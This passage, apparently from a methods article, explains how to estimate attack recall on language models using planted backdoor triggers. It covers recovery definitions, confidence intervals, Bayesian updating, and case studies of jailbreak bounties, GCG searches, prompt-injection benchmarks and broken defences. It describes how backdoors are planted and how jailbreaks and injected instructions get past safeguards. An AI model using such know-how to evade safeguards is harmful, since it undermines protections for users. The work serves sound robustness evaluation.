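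On the last model, the contestant Krystof Mitka missed only the exclamation mark, and the resulting string had nearly the same effect as the planted one. On the fourth, Mitka found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, but two other teams found different strings with stronger effects. Only one of these appears in the report's text, but both are in its table. The strongest string shared no tokens with the planted one. If only exact matches count as recoveries, Mitka's is the only success on that model, though it ranks third by effect.

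Functional recovery also needs a threshold, because the effect is a matter of degree. On the first model, the best submission lowered the average score from 2.7 to −7.0, about two-thirds of the drop the planted string caused. Whether that counts as a recovery depends on how much harm the tester wants to rule out. In an earlier check by the organisers, random strings lowered the same model's score from 2.8 to −0.5, so the threshold has to be a much larger drop than that.

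How contestants found the strings also affects what the result implies about attacks. The two leading teams compared the numbers that represent each token in the five models. All five started from the same base model, so the tokens whose numbers had changed most in one model probably belonged to its planted string. For four of the models, this let the first-placed team, TML, cut about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. For the remaining model, the other leading team, Mitka, used the comparison to pick out "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organisers had hinted that some of the strings were readable English, and Mitka guessed the missing pieces.

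This is good investigative work, but it depends on traces that planting left in the weights, and a natural adversarial prompt leaves no such traces. TML's strongest string on the fourth model was unrelated to the planted one and came instead from using gradients to make the model's usual refusal less likely. That approach is much closer to how an attacker would search an ordinary model.

The same limit applies to Khilar's method, which examines weights instead of searching for prompts. In a test with six trigger phrases, it returned one token per model. When Khilar compared the models against either of two reference models, the token belonged to the trigger in all six cases. With a third reference model, it did in four cases, and the other two tokens came from decoys. An investigator can use a correct fragment, such as "undra" from "Tundra beacon:", to decide where to look, but six out of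 six here doesn't measure how well a prompt search would do.

### Picking the trigger out of a list

Some methods return a ranked list of candidates, and testers count how often the planted trigger comes first or near the top. This suits auditors who can check several candidates by hand. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), the trigger was again "Tell me seriously", and the method ranked single tokens by how strongly they seemed to produce the payload. On all five poisoned models, "seriously" came between second and fifth. The method would score 0 out of 5 if only first place counted and 5 out of 5 if any place in the top five did, so testers should choose the cut-off before they see the ranks.

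In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried both searching and ranking on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads included complying with harmful requests, labelling unsafe messages as safe and giving gloomy answers. The triggers ranged from the single token "pls" to writing the whole prompt in Gen-Z slang.

They ran GCG for up to 300 steps to search for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". They also tried a variant that kept this goal and pushed the model's internal activity away from refusal. The paper says that three gradient-based methods failed but describes only these two. The accompanying post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that both methods recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. The searches instead found general jailbreak suffixes, which are strings that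 get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

That 0% would be a badly misleading measure of attacker recall. GCG was run to find any suffix that worked, and it found some. Its objective did not favour "pls" over other strings, and a five-token suffix could contain a one-token trigger but not match it exactly. The result is a problem for someone who wants to know what an attacker planted, but it is no reason to doubt GCG as a test of robustness.

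Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens for each model and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and ranked in the top three in 17.

Since the trigger was always on the list, these results show how well the method recognises a trigger, not how well it finds one. For a method that has to build its own list,

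chance of recovery = chance that the list contains the trigger × chance that the trigger then ranks first

The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a particular token about 19% of the time. If a listed token had a 50% chance of ranking first, the overall chance would be about 9%. Trying the whole vocabulary would solve this for single tokens but take roughly five times as much compute. It wouldn't help with a phrase such as "the year is 2027", another of the triggers, because there are far too many possible phrases to list. *CSO-LLM* (2026) ran into a similar limit with PICCOLO, whose candidate list didn't include the trigger "mb", and left PICCOLO out of that comparison. A tester estimating how often a method finds triggers should count such a case as a failure.

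The 14 failures to rank first are also hard to interpret because some backdoors barely worked. On OLMo-3-7B, for instance, the strongest backdoor for gloomy answers succeeded only 5% of the time, so a low rank there is not evidence of a flaw in the ranking method.

Ranking first can be just as uninformative. On Qwen3-4B, with a backdoor for labelling unsafe messages as safe, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the label. Every list has a top candidate, even a list made from a clean model, so an auditor learns something only if that candidate is clearly better than the rest. Here it could be only slightly better. With about 150 prompts, each prompt counts for 0.7 percentage points, so the order near the top can depend on one or two replies. An auditor who didn't already know the trigger would have had thousands of working tokens to choose from.

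On other models, random tokens worked better than the planted trigger, which ranked 23rd in one case and 345th in another. On Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, a trigger for complying with harmful requests ranked first and worked 97% of the time, while the median random token worked 53% of the time. That gap is meaningful, but the model was also easy to jailbreak without the trigger.

Planting a backdoor can also inflate functional recovery by weakening the model. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models were much more open to ordinary jailbreaks, so an attack can look better on such models than it would on the original. Testers can check for this by trying every recovered input on a clean copy, trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. If an input also works there, the attack has found a natural adversarial prompt, which is direct evidence against a claim that the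 clean copy has none. If it works only on the backdoored copy, the attack has found something that planting created.

Exact recovery is hard to define when the trigger is an idea. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoors on various ways of referring to Joe Biden. On Llama-3.1-8B, references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also produced the payload, up to 97% of the time. A method that returned "Barack Obama" would have found a working input and the right general subject, but not the planted person. The tester has to decide in advance which of these counts as a recovery.

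### Matching the count to the claim

| Claim | Suitable count | Error from using the wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| If a working input existed, this attack would probably have found it. | Functional recovery, with the recovered inputs also tried on a clean copy | Exact recovery treats other working inputs as failures. On the ToxScreen models, GCG would get 0% although it found jailbreaks, and the tester would underestimate its recall. |
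| This method found the trigger that somebody planted. | Exact recovery, with a definition of a close match fixed in advance | Functional recovery accepts an unrelated jailbreak. The developer may block that string and leave the backdoor in place. |
| This method can pick the trigger out of a list. | The trigger's rank, its lead over the other candidates and how the tester made the list | Treating first place as a successful search ignores triggers that would never have been on the list. If most candidates work, first place doesn't identify the trigger either. |
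| The recovered text resembles the trigger. | A similarity score, compared with the score for random text | Reading the score as a probability turns 0.167 into "one trigger in six", when the contestants had identified none. |

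## Turning recoveries into an estimate with a margin of error

Once the tester has fixed a rule for success, each planted trigger is a hit or a miss, and k hits among n triggers give a recovery rate of k/n. The tester wants to know the rate over all the triggers that the planting method could produce, and a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate of it. An attack that recovers 8 of 20 triggers might recover 5 or 11 of another 20 planted in the same way.

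### From a count to an interval

If the true recovery rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of exactly k recoveries in n cases is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains every value of p that fits the count reasonably well. For 8 recoveries in 20, the lower end is the value of p at which 8 or more recoveries would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which 8 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from about 19% to 64%, so the attack might find only one trigger in five or nearly two in three. Testing more triggers narrows the interval, to about 30% to 50% for 40 recoveries in 100 and about 36% to 44% for 200 in 500.

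Many evaluations instead use a shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 cases, its supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If the attack recovers nothing, the shortcut gives a margin of zero, even though 20 failures don't prove that the attack can never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which is 22% to 61% for 8 of 20, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For a safety check, though, an interval that is slightly too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

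When an attack recovers none of 20 triggers, the tester needs only an upper bound. A one-sided 95% bound is the value of p at which 20 straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which gives 15% here. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

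Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were. The same question applies to failed attacks. If an attack fails on all of 100 harmful behaviours, the rule puts its success rate below about 3%. But that rate is v × r, so if the attack's recall, r, is low, the share of reachable behaviours, v, could be much higher.

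The rule also applies when an attack recovers every trigger. Recovering all of 20 triggers gives a one-sided lower bound of about 86% on recall. Raising that bound to 95% would take 59 recoveries out of 59, and raising it to 99% would take 299 out of 299. A claim that no working input exists needs recall close to 1, so a perfect score on 20 triggers doesn't support it, even if planted and natural prompts are equally hard to find.

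### Triggers that succeed or fail together

These calculations assume that cases are independent, but planted triggers often aren't. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the 800 triggers that contestants had to find came in 80 groups of ten, with one payload per group. If a payload is easy to elicit, an attack may do well on all ten of its triggers.

Researchers who run trials on whole classrooms or clinics have the same problem, and they correct for it with a design effect:

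design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample = n / design effect

Here m is the number of triggers in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Grouping doesn't affect the margin of error when ρ is 0, while a ρ of 1 means all the triggers in a group are recovered or missed together. With groups of ten and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 800 triggers provide about as much information as 145 independent ones. At a recovery rate of 40%, the margin of error grows from about 3.4 to 8 percentage points.

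Adding triggers to existing groups hardly narrows the margin of error. Doubling each group to 20 triggers would raise the effective sample size from 145 to 152, while doubling the number of groups would raise it to 291. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* similarly advises that the number of groups usually matters more than their size.

The correlation also depends on what counts as a recovery. Under functional recovery, a search that targets only the payload is the same for all ten triggers, so ρ is 1 and the 800 triggers count as 80 independent cases. Under exact recovery, the attack might find some of the ten and miss the others, and the tester can estimate ρ from the results. If the attack recovers nothing, however, the results contain no information about ρ, and the safest choice is to count groups. The upper bound is then just under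 4% for 80 groups, compared with 0.4% for 800 independent triggers.

This correction has limits. Bowyer and colleagues tested a related one, clustered standard errors, and found that it still gave unreliable intervals in small samples. A statistical model that explicitly included differences between groups did better. The tester also has to plant triggers in several models, because the variation in recovery rate between models can't be calculated from only one.

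### Repeated runs on the same trigger

Many attacks involve randomness, so a tester may run them several times on each trigger. Five runs on each of 20 triggers give 100 results, but treating those results as independent can make the margin of error far too small. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for analysing evaluations, notes that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

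The two kinds of variation also have different consequences. Suppose two attacks each succeed in 40 of those 100 runs. Attack A recovers the same eight triggers every time and never recovers the other twelve. Attack B has a 40% chance on every trigger in every run. If the tester allows five runs per trigger and counts a trigger as recovered when any run succeeds, A still recovers 40%, but B recovers on average

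1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

The total of 40 in 100 can't distinguish the two, so testers should report the results for each trigger separately.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar effect when they sent 100 harmful requests repeatedly to two LLaMA 2 chat models. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Except at the highest temperatures, the average chance that a single reply complied stayed at about 20%. But the share of requests that got at least one compliant reply in 49 tries rose with temperature. As temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which can make at least one success in 49 tries likely.

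### What a reported rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and that people should compare two rates only if the underlying probabilities are comparable. That probability depends on which requests the tester draws from, what counts as success, what resources the attacker has, and how the tester combines the results of several attempts at one request.

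One study reported success rates of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG on the same LLaMA 2 model. GCG got one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 (eight samples at each of 49 settings) and only the best counted. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The GCG rate measures success in a single try and the Generation Exploitation rate measures success in any of 392, so testing more requests would not have made them comparable.

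A recovery rate estimates the probability that an attack, with its settings and budget, recovers a trigger drawn from the tester's planting method. Attacker recall is the corresponding probability for natural adversarial prompts. If the tester changes the budget, number of restarts, stopping rule or judge between the planted test and the real attack, the two probabilities can differ even when planted triggers and natural prompts are equally hard to find.

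Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much an attack's success rate can depend on its budget and number of restarts. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32%. When they cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, its rate fell to 16%, and giving DeepInception five replies per request instead of one raised its rate to 66%. A planted test that allowed five searches would therefore be a poor guide to a real attack that ran only one.

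Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) report in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that attack success rates also vary substantially with settings such as the prompt template and the number of conversation rounds. If testers tune an attack on planted triggers, they should use the same settings on the real model.

The stopping rule is easy to get wrong because the tester knows that each planted case has a solution and may be tempted to keep searching until the attack finds it. On the real model, the same tester might give up after a few hundred steps, so the recovery rate would overestimate recall. Fixing the maximum number of steps in advance avoids this.

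The judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply is a success, can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. The attack's success rate was 96% when they counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a language model graded the replies for refusal, detail and persuasiveness. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed just translated the request back into English.

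Planted tests often don't need a judge, because the tester can check replies for the exact payload. But if the real attack relies on a judge, the planted replies should go through it too, so that the recovery rate includes the judge's mistakes. If the search stops at the first apparent success, a false positive can also end it before it finds a working prompt.

### Correcting for chance

A judge that is wrong on only 1% of failed replies would, if its errors were independent, report at least one success in 50 tries about 39.5% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If the judge never misses a real success, and c is the chance that a case counts as a success when the attack has really failed, it becomes

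observed rate = s + c × (1 − s), so s = (observed rate − c) / (1 − c)

Here s is the corrected rate and c is the chance floor. The same formula can correct for lucky guesses, with the random control's success rate as c. In the earlier example with ten working tokens, the attack recovered 18 of 20 triggers and the control had an 18% chance, so the corrected rate is

(0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 88%

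A lucky guess that produces the payload is a working input, but subtracting it makes sense because the same luck is unlikely to help against natural prompts that are much harder to guess.

The tester should correct both ends of the interval as well. With 100 working tokens, the attack recovered 20 of 20 triggers, and the control had an 86% chance of recovering each one. The corrected rate is 100%, but the uncorrected interval starts at 83%, below the control's rate, so the result is consistent with an attack that only guesses. Estimating the control's rate from a small number of runs adds further uncertainty.

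This correction works only if each case is scored as a hit or a miss. The best "recall" score in the 2023 contest was 0.167, and random sentences would have scored an estimated 0.14 to 0.17. Depending on which chance score is used, the formula gives a recovery rate anywhere from about 3% to slightly below zero, although no contestant had identified the intended triggers. The formula assumes that the excess over chance comes from complete hits, but with a similarity score it can come from guesses that share slightly more words with the triggers.

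### Cases that have to succeed

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which triggers the tester planted, but not for a broken test. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that use tools such as email and databases. In these attacks, someone hides a malicious instruction in a document or message that the agent will read. The benchmark's software inserted the instruction only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases, and it gave no warning when nothing matched. As a result, 39 of the 43 malicious instructions never reached the agent, but the benchmark counted all 43 as attacks.

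The scoring was also wrong. It recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required that tool. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by what the agent did with the tool, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. The reported attack success rate against one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was 62.8%. With working software, the model read the malicious text in 41 of 43 attacks and never obeyed it. The 95% interval for 0 of 43 still extends to 8.2%, and Shaw warns that the result doesn't show the model is safe, because nobody had adapted the attacks to it.

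A planted case could have exposed both faults. The testers could have given every scenario its own email address for stolen data and first run a simple script that obeys every instruction it reads. The script should have sent data to 43 addresses, but it would have reached only four. A second script that did only the user's task should have scored zero, but the faulty scoring would have recorded successes.

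The same fault in a planted-trigger test would limit even a perfect attack to 4 recoveries in 43. The tester would report a rate of 9% with an interval of about 3% to 22%, and the attack would look weak. To prevent this, testers can submit each planted trigger through the same software and judge that will handle the attack's candidates. If a reliable trigger doesn't register as a success, the test is broken. Shaw's replacement software makes similar checks automatically and doesn't start if it can't put an instruction where it belongs.

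The model also has to be able to do what the attacker wants. Shaw gave four models ten trivial tasks that required tools. Three completed all ten, while qwen2.5-coder:7b completed none because it wrote ordinary text instead of valid tool calls. Attacks on that model would have failed whether or not it was robust, so Shaw classed its security as unmeasurable.

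## Revising confidence in a robustness claim

Suppose a tester has estimated an attack's recall, and the attack then fails on the real model. The failure is some evidence that no working input exists, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let p be the tester's confidence in the claim before the attack (the prior) and r the attack's recall. If the claim is true, the attack is certain to fail, because there is nothing to find. If the claim is false, the attack fails with probability 1 − r. After a failure, the tester's confidence should therefore be

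p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r))

A failed attack multiplies the odds against the robustness claim by 1 − r, where r is the attack's recall. If confidence in the claim starts at 50%, a failed attack with a recall of 11.1% (ARCA's recovery rate on GPT-2) raises it only to 53%. With a recall of 50% it rises to 67%, and with a recall of 90% it rises to 91%.

Here r is the recall for natural adversarial prompts, so using a recovery rate for r assumes that planted triggers are about as hard to find as those prompts.

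The formula also requires an agreed definition of success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but its developer, Anthropic, replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Until the two sides agree on a definition, one will count the attempt as a refutation of the robustness claim and the other will count it as another failed attack.

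A genuine attack success refutes the robustness claim, whatever the attack's recall. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical paper on rewording text to fool a classifier, recommends reporting the search procedure alongside the result when an attack fails.

### How a missed trigger lowers confidence

Testers rarely know r. One simple starting point is to treat every recall from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which makes the average 50%. If the attack then recovers k of n planted triggers, the average becomes

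(k + 1) / (n + 2)

For a single failed attack on the real model, the tester can use this average as r. The table starts from 50% confidence in the claim.

| Planted triggers recovered | Average recall | Confidence after one failed real attack |
|---|---|---|
| No planted test | 50% | 67% |
| 0 of 1 | 33% | 60% |
| 0 of 10 | 8% | 52% |
| 8 of 20 | 41% | 63% |
| 10 of 10 | 92% | 92% |

One missed trigger lowers confidence from 67% to 60%, and ten misses out of ten lower it to 52%. The misses show that the attack would probably have failed on the real model whether or not that model was robust, so they take away the support that the failure seemed to give. Confidence never drops below the original 50%, however many triggers the attack misses, because the misses don't show that a working input exists.

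The drop can still be large. Someone who had assumed a recall of 90% would have been 91% confident in the claim after the attack failed, and should fall back to about 52% on learning that the attack recovered none of ten planted triggers. Their confidence falls because they have lost nearly all of the evidence for the claim, without gaining any evidence against it.

A planted-trigger test can't raise confidence in a model by itself. An attack that recovers ten of ten planted triggers is probably good, but until someone runs it on the real model, confidence in that model should stay at 50%.

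### When a miss counts against the defence

These calculations assume that the attack is equally likely to miss a planted trigger whether or not the robustness claim is true. That assumption fails if the defence causes the miss. Zimmermann and colleagues note that an attack's strength depends on the defence it faces, because some defences hinder particular attacks. For example, a defence might make gradients useless to an attacker without removing any of the inputs that would succeed as attacks.

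Suppose a developer adds a defence, and an attack that used to succeed stops working. The defence may have removed the working inputs, or it may only have made them harder for this attack to find. Say the two are equally likely at the outset. If the defence removed the inputs, the attack would still recover 80% of triggers planted in the defended model. If it only obstructs the search, the attack would find 10% of working inputs, planted or natural. The attack now fails on the real model and also misses one planted trigger. The probability that the defence removed the inputs is

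(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 20%

Here the miss does lower confidence below where it started, because it is evidence about how the defence works.

To find out whether a defence is obstructing the attack's search, testers can plant the same triggers in copies of the model with and without the defence. If the attack misses them in both, the attack is weak, and confidence in the robustness claim should return to roughly its prior level. If it recovers them only in the undefended copies, the defence is obstructing the search, and the developer needs a different attack. This result doesn't prove that the real model is vulnerable, because some defences may both obstruct a search and remove working inputs.

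### Repeated failures

If an attack has a known recall of 50% and its runs are independent, ten failed runs multiply the odds that the claim is false by 0.5¹⁰, or about one thousandth. A starting confidence of 50% in the claim therefore rises to 99.9%.

When the recall is unknown, ten failures are worth far less. Treating every value of r as equally likely, the chance of ten failures on a vulnerable model is the average of (1 − r)¹⁰ over all values from 0 to 1:

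∫₀¹ (1 − r)¹⁰ dr = 1/11

Ten failures raise confidence in the robustness claim only to 92%, because each failure is also evidence that the attack is weak. If a working input does exist, the tester should expect a recall of only about one in twelve after ten failures, so an eleventh failure would be likely.

Even the factor of 1/11 assumes that each run is a fresh chance to succeed. The two attacks described earlier each succeeded in 40 of 100 runs on planted triggers. Attack B had a 40% chance on every trigger in every run, so if it behaves the same way on the real model, ten failures multiply the odds against the claim by 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Attack A always recovered the same eight triggers and always missed the other twelve. If it behaves the same way on the real model, its first failure multiplies the odds by 0.6 and the next nine add no evidence, so ten failed runs raise confidence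 from 50% to only 63%.

Real attacks can behave somewhat like Attack A. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences for language models. One of their attacks used a language model to propose malicious instructions and improve them over up to 800 queries. It usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, so a failure after 800 was not much stronger evidence of robustness than a failure after 200. Results varied widely from run to run, so they suspect several independent searches would do better than one long one.

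Failures of different attacks can be linked too. Many developers train their defences on known attacks. If a defence then blocks ten old jailbreaks from the collection it was trained on, the ten failures share a cause and are only weak evidence that the defence would block an attack the developer has never seen.

### Models with many weaknesses

So far r has been the chance of finding at least one working input, however many there are. An attack that is unlikely to find any particular weakness may still be likely to find something if the model has many. If it has an 11.1% chance of finding each of 20 weaknesses, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one find is

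1 − (1 − 0.111)²⁰ ≈ 90%

A failed attack can be good evidence against one kind of vulnerability and poor evidence against another. If a model were equally likely to have either no weaknesses or 20 independent ones, a failed attack would raise confidence in the robustness claim from 50% to 91%. If the alternative were a single weakness, confidence would rise to only 53%. A developer could therefore use a weak attack to argue that a model doesn't have many weaknesses, but not that it has none.

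The argument depends heavily on the finds being independent. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of 20 weaknesses at different correlations, under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes.

| Correlation between outcomes | Chance of at least one find |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 1 | 11% |

There are several reasons to expect a high correlation. The 20 weaknesses may be variations on one trick, so an attack that doesn't try the trick misses all of them. A search that only adds short suffixes will never find weaknesses that need a long conversation. And a filter that blocks the attack's usual output may block it every time. A tester can get some idea of the correlation by planting several triggers in each copy. If the attack tends to find either all of a copy's triggers or none, the tester shouldn't count on the number of weaknesses to make up for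 low recall.

### Choosing the prior

A prior of 50% is usually too high for a claim that no working input exists. Few of the defences proposed for image classifiers withstood later attacks, and the record for language models looks no better so far.

Nasr and colleagues studied twelve defences meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Their evaluations had generally used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose searches not adapted to the defence. With adapted attacks and much more computing power, Nasr and colleagues got success rates above 90% against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters they tested, still let 71% of attacks succeed.

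Running the same attack on the undefended model is an easy control that would have exposed some of the weak testing. A standard fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while the adapted search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer could therefore have added a useless defence to it and truthfully reported a 0% success rate for the fixed attack.

Nasr and colleagues picked well-known defences that covered a range of techniques, so the twelve aren't a random sample. If they were, their record would put the share of defences that hold up below about 22%, with 95% confidence. Evidence from other kinds of system also suggests that few defences hold up. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports finding universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested, though the expert time needed to find them is increasing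 for certain models.

Part of the same study shows how much harm a bad prior can do. In 29 scenarios, Nasr and colleagues compared their search attack with the results of a competition that had more than 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, so each had a working input, and the search found one in 20 of the 29 (69%). This is close to a direct measurement of recall on natural prompts, without planting. The margin of error is wide because the result comes from a single search per scenario and the scenarios share models and defences.

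Suppose a tester knows that the recall is 69% but not what the human participants found. If the tester starts out 50% confident that a scenario is robust, a failed search on that scenario would raise this confidence to 76%. The search failed nine times, and the tester would have been wrong each time. The recall was right, but the 50% prior was far too high for a group of systems in which none was robust.

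The next table gives the confidence that a tester should have after one failed attack, for three priors.

| Prior | Recall 11.1% | Recall 50% | Recall 90% | Recall 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 22% | 33% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

If a robustness claim has a 5% prior probability of being true, it remains more likely false than true after an attack that detects nine in ten weaknesses finds none. Reaching 95% confidence would require an attack with a recall of about 99.7%. A tester who began by treating all values of recall as equally likely would need to recover 359 out of 359 planted triggers to justify using that figure. Most developers cannot achieve this, which is a good reason to make narrower claims.

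A higher prior is reasonable when there is a structural reason for the defence to work. Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which an AI agent settles on its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Text that arrives later can't change which actions the agent takes, so the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful, but the case for them rests on their design rather than on failed attacks.

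The prior also shouldn't include evidence the tester will use to update it. If a developer is 50% confident because an internal team already failed to break the model, entering that failure into the formula counts it twice.

### The Constitutional Classifiers claim

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a well-known robustness claim about a defence for Anthropic's Claude models. Additional models screen users' messages and Claude's replies, and block anything that looks dangerous. They define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful queries in some field. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for one and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear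 weapons.

The paper reports that no participant found a universal jailbreak that got the guarded model to answer most of the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half that detail. Nine contained more than six answers with half the detail, but none contained more than five with full detail.

This is a record of what happened, so it doesn't depend on anyone's recall. But Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that their approach effectively defends against universal jailbreaks depends on how likely the participants were to find one if it existed. They warn that the participants were only a subset of potential attackers, and that further testing will probably expose vulnerabilities.

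Confidence in a robustness claim also depends on what counts as a find. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after a classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the fault wasn't in the classifiers. That exclusion is fair when the claim is only about the classifiers, but the attack would have counted as a success against the whole system.

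Their account of the programme doesn't mention a test of the participants with a known answer. The closest thing is a replay of a random tenth of the participants' prompts. About 16% of these prompts succeeded on a model with no safety training, compared with 0.5% when both classifiers were on. The 16% is probably low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. In another test, machine-generated jailbreaks worked 86% of the time on Claude without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with an improved version of the classifiers. Both comparisons show that the classifiers block many prompts that would otherwise work, but not how likely skilled people are to find a new jailbreak.

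Without a control, the tester has to treat the programme's recall as unknown. If every recall value is equally likely, the programme's failure to find anything raises confidence in the robustness claim from 50% to 67%, or from 10% to 18%.

Anthropic could have run a control by leaving one family of jailbreaks out of the classifiers' training, confirming that the gap allowed a universal jailbreak, and giving that system to similar participants without telling them about it. The programme would be only one trial, though, and repeating thousands of hours of work for each planted gap would be expensive. Smaller teams with fewer hours would be cheaper, but they would measure recall only at that level of effort.

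Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanied the paper, describes a later public demonstration, held in February 2025. In it, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. For the first five days nobody got all eight. Over the next two days four people did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had lasted only five days, it would have produced another clean result. The demonstration doesn't directly refute the earlier claim, because the questions were different and an automatic grader gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would get.

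A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), tested four systems with similar bounty programmes. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in a rebuilt version of the original design, after an average of 27 hours. This doesn't refute the 2025 result either, because the prototype had been far stricter and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Participants found one universal jailbreak in the second system, after 100 hours.

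The third system comes closest to a known-answer test. Participants made 569,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the programme had missed some weaknesses.

The programme also found no universal jailbreak in the fourth and newest system, after about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. If the third system counts as one miss in one known case, the average estimate of the programme's recall is 33%. With that recall, the latest failure to find a jailbreak raises the probability that the fourth system has none from 50% to 60%, or from 10% to 14%, depending on the prior.

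Adding the first two systems would raise the record to two finds in three, but it would bias the estimate. Those systems count as known cases only because the programme found their jailbreaks. If the programme and outsiders had both missed the jailbreaks, the systems wouldn't be in the count. A fair estimate of recall needs weaknesses that someone established independently of the search.

Participants also found one high-risk vulnerability in the newest system, compared with five in the third, where high-risk means that an attack worked on more than five of the eight questions. But they made far fewer attempts on the newest system. At the third system's rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, they would still have found one or none nearly half the time.

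These results are better evidence that a universal jailbreak is hard to find than that none exists. About 183 people actively tried to break the 2025 prototype and none of them found a universal jailbreak, so it was evidently hard for people like them in the time they had. A developer can say this without knowing the programme's recall, provided they specify who tried, for how long and with what help.

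### Wording the claim

A tester should publish the recovery count next to the failed attack, along with the search procedure, the budget and the kinds of prompt covered. Readers will have different priors, so the estimated recall is more useful to them than a final level of confidence. The last column of the table shows what a reader with a prior of 20% should conclude if planted and natural prompts are equally hard to find.

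| Recall | Planted triggers recovered | Suitable wording | Confidence from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 20 | "The attack found no working prompt, but it also missed 18 of 20 planted triggers. Its failure is very weak evidence that the model is robust." | 22% |
| Middling | 10 of 20 | "The attack found no working prompt. It recovered half of the planted triggers, so it could easily have missed a working prompt that was about as hard to find." | 33% |
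| High | 59 of 59 | "The attack found no working prompt and recovered all 59 planted triggers. It would very probably have found a working prompt of the kind we searched for, unless such prompts are harder to find than the triggers. We did not test other kinds of prompt or larger budgets." | 94% |

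## Checking whether planted triggers resemble natural adversarial prompts

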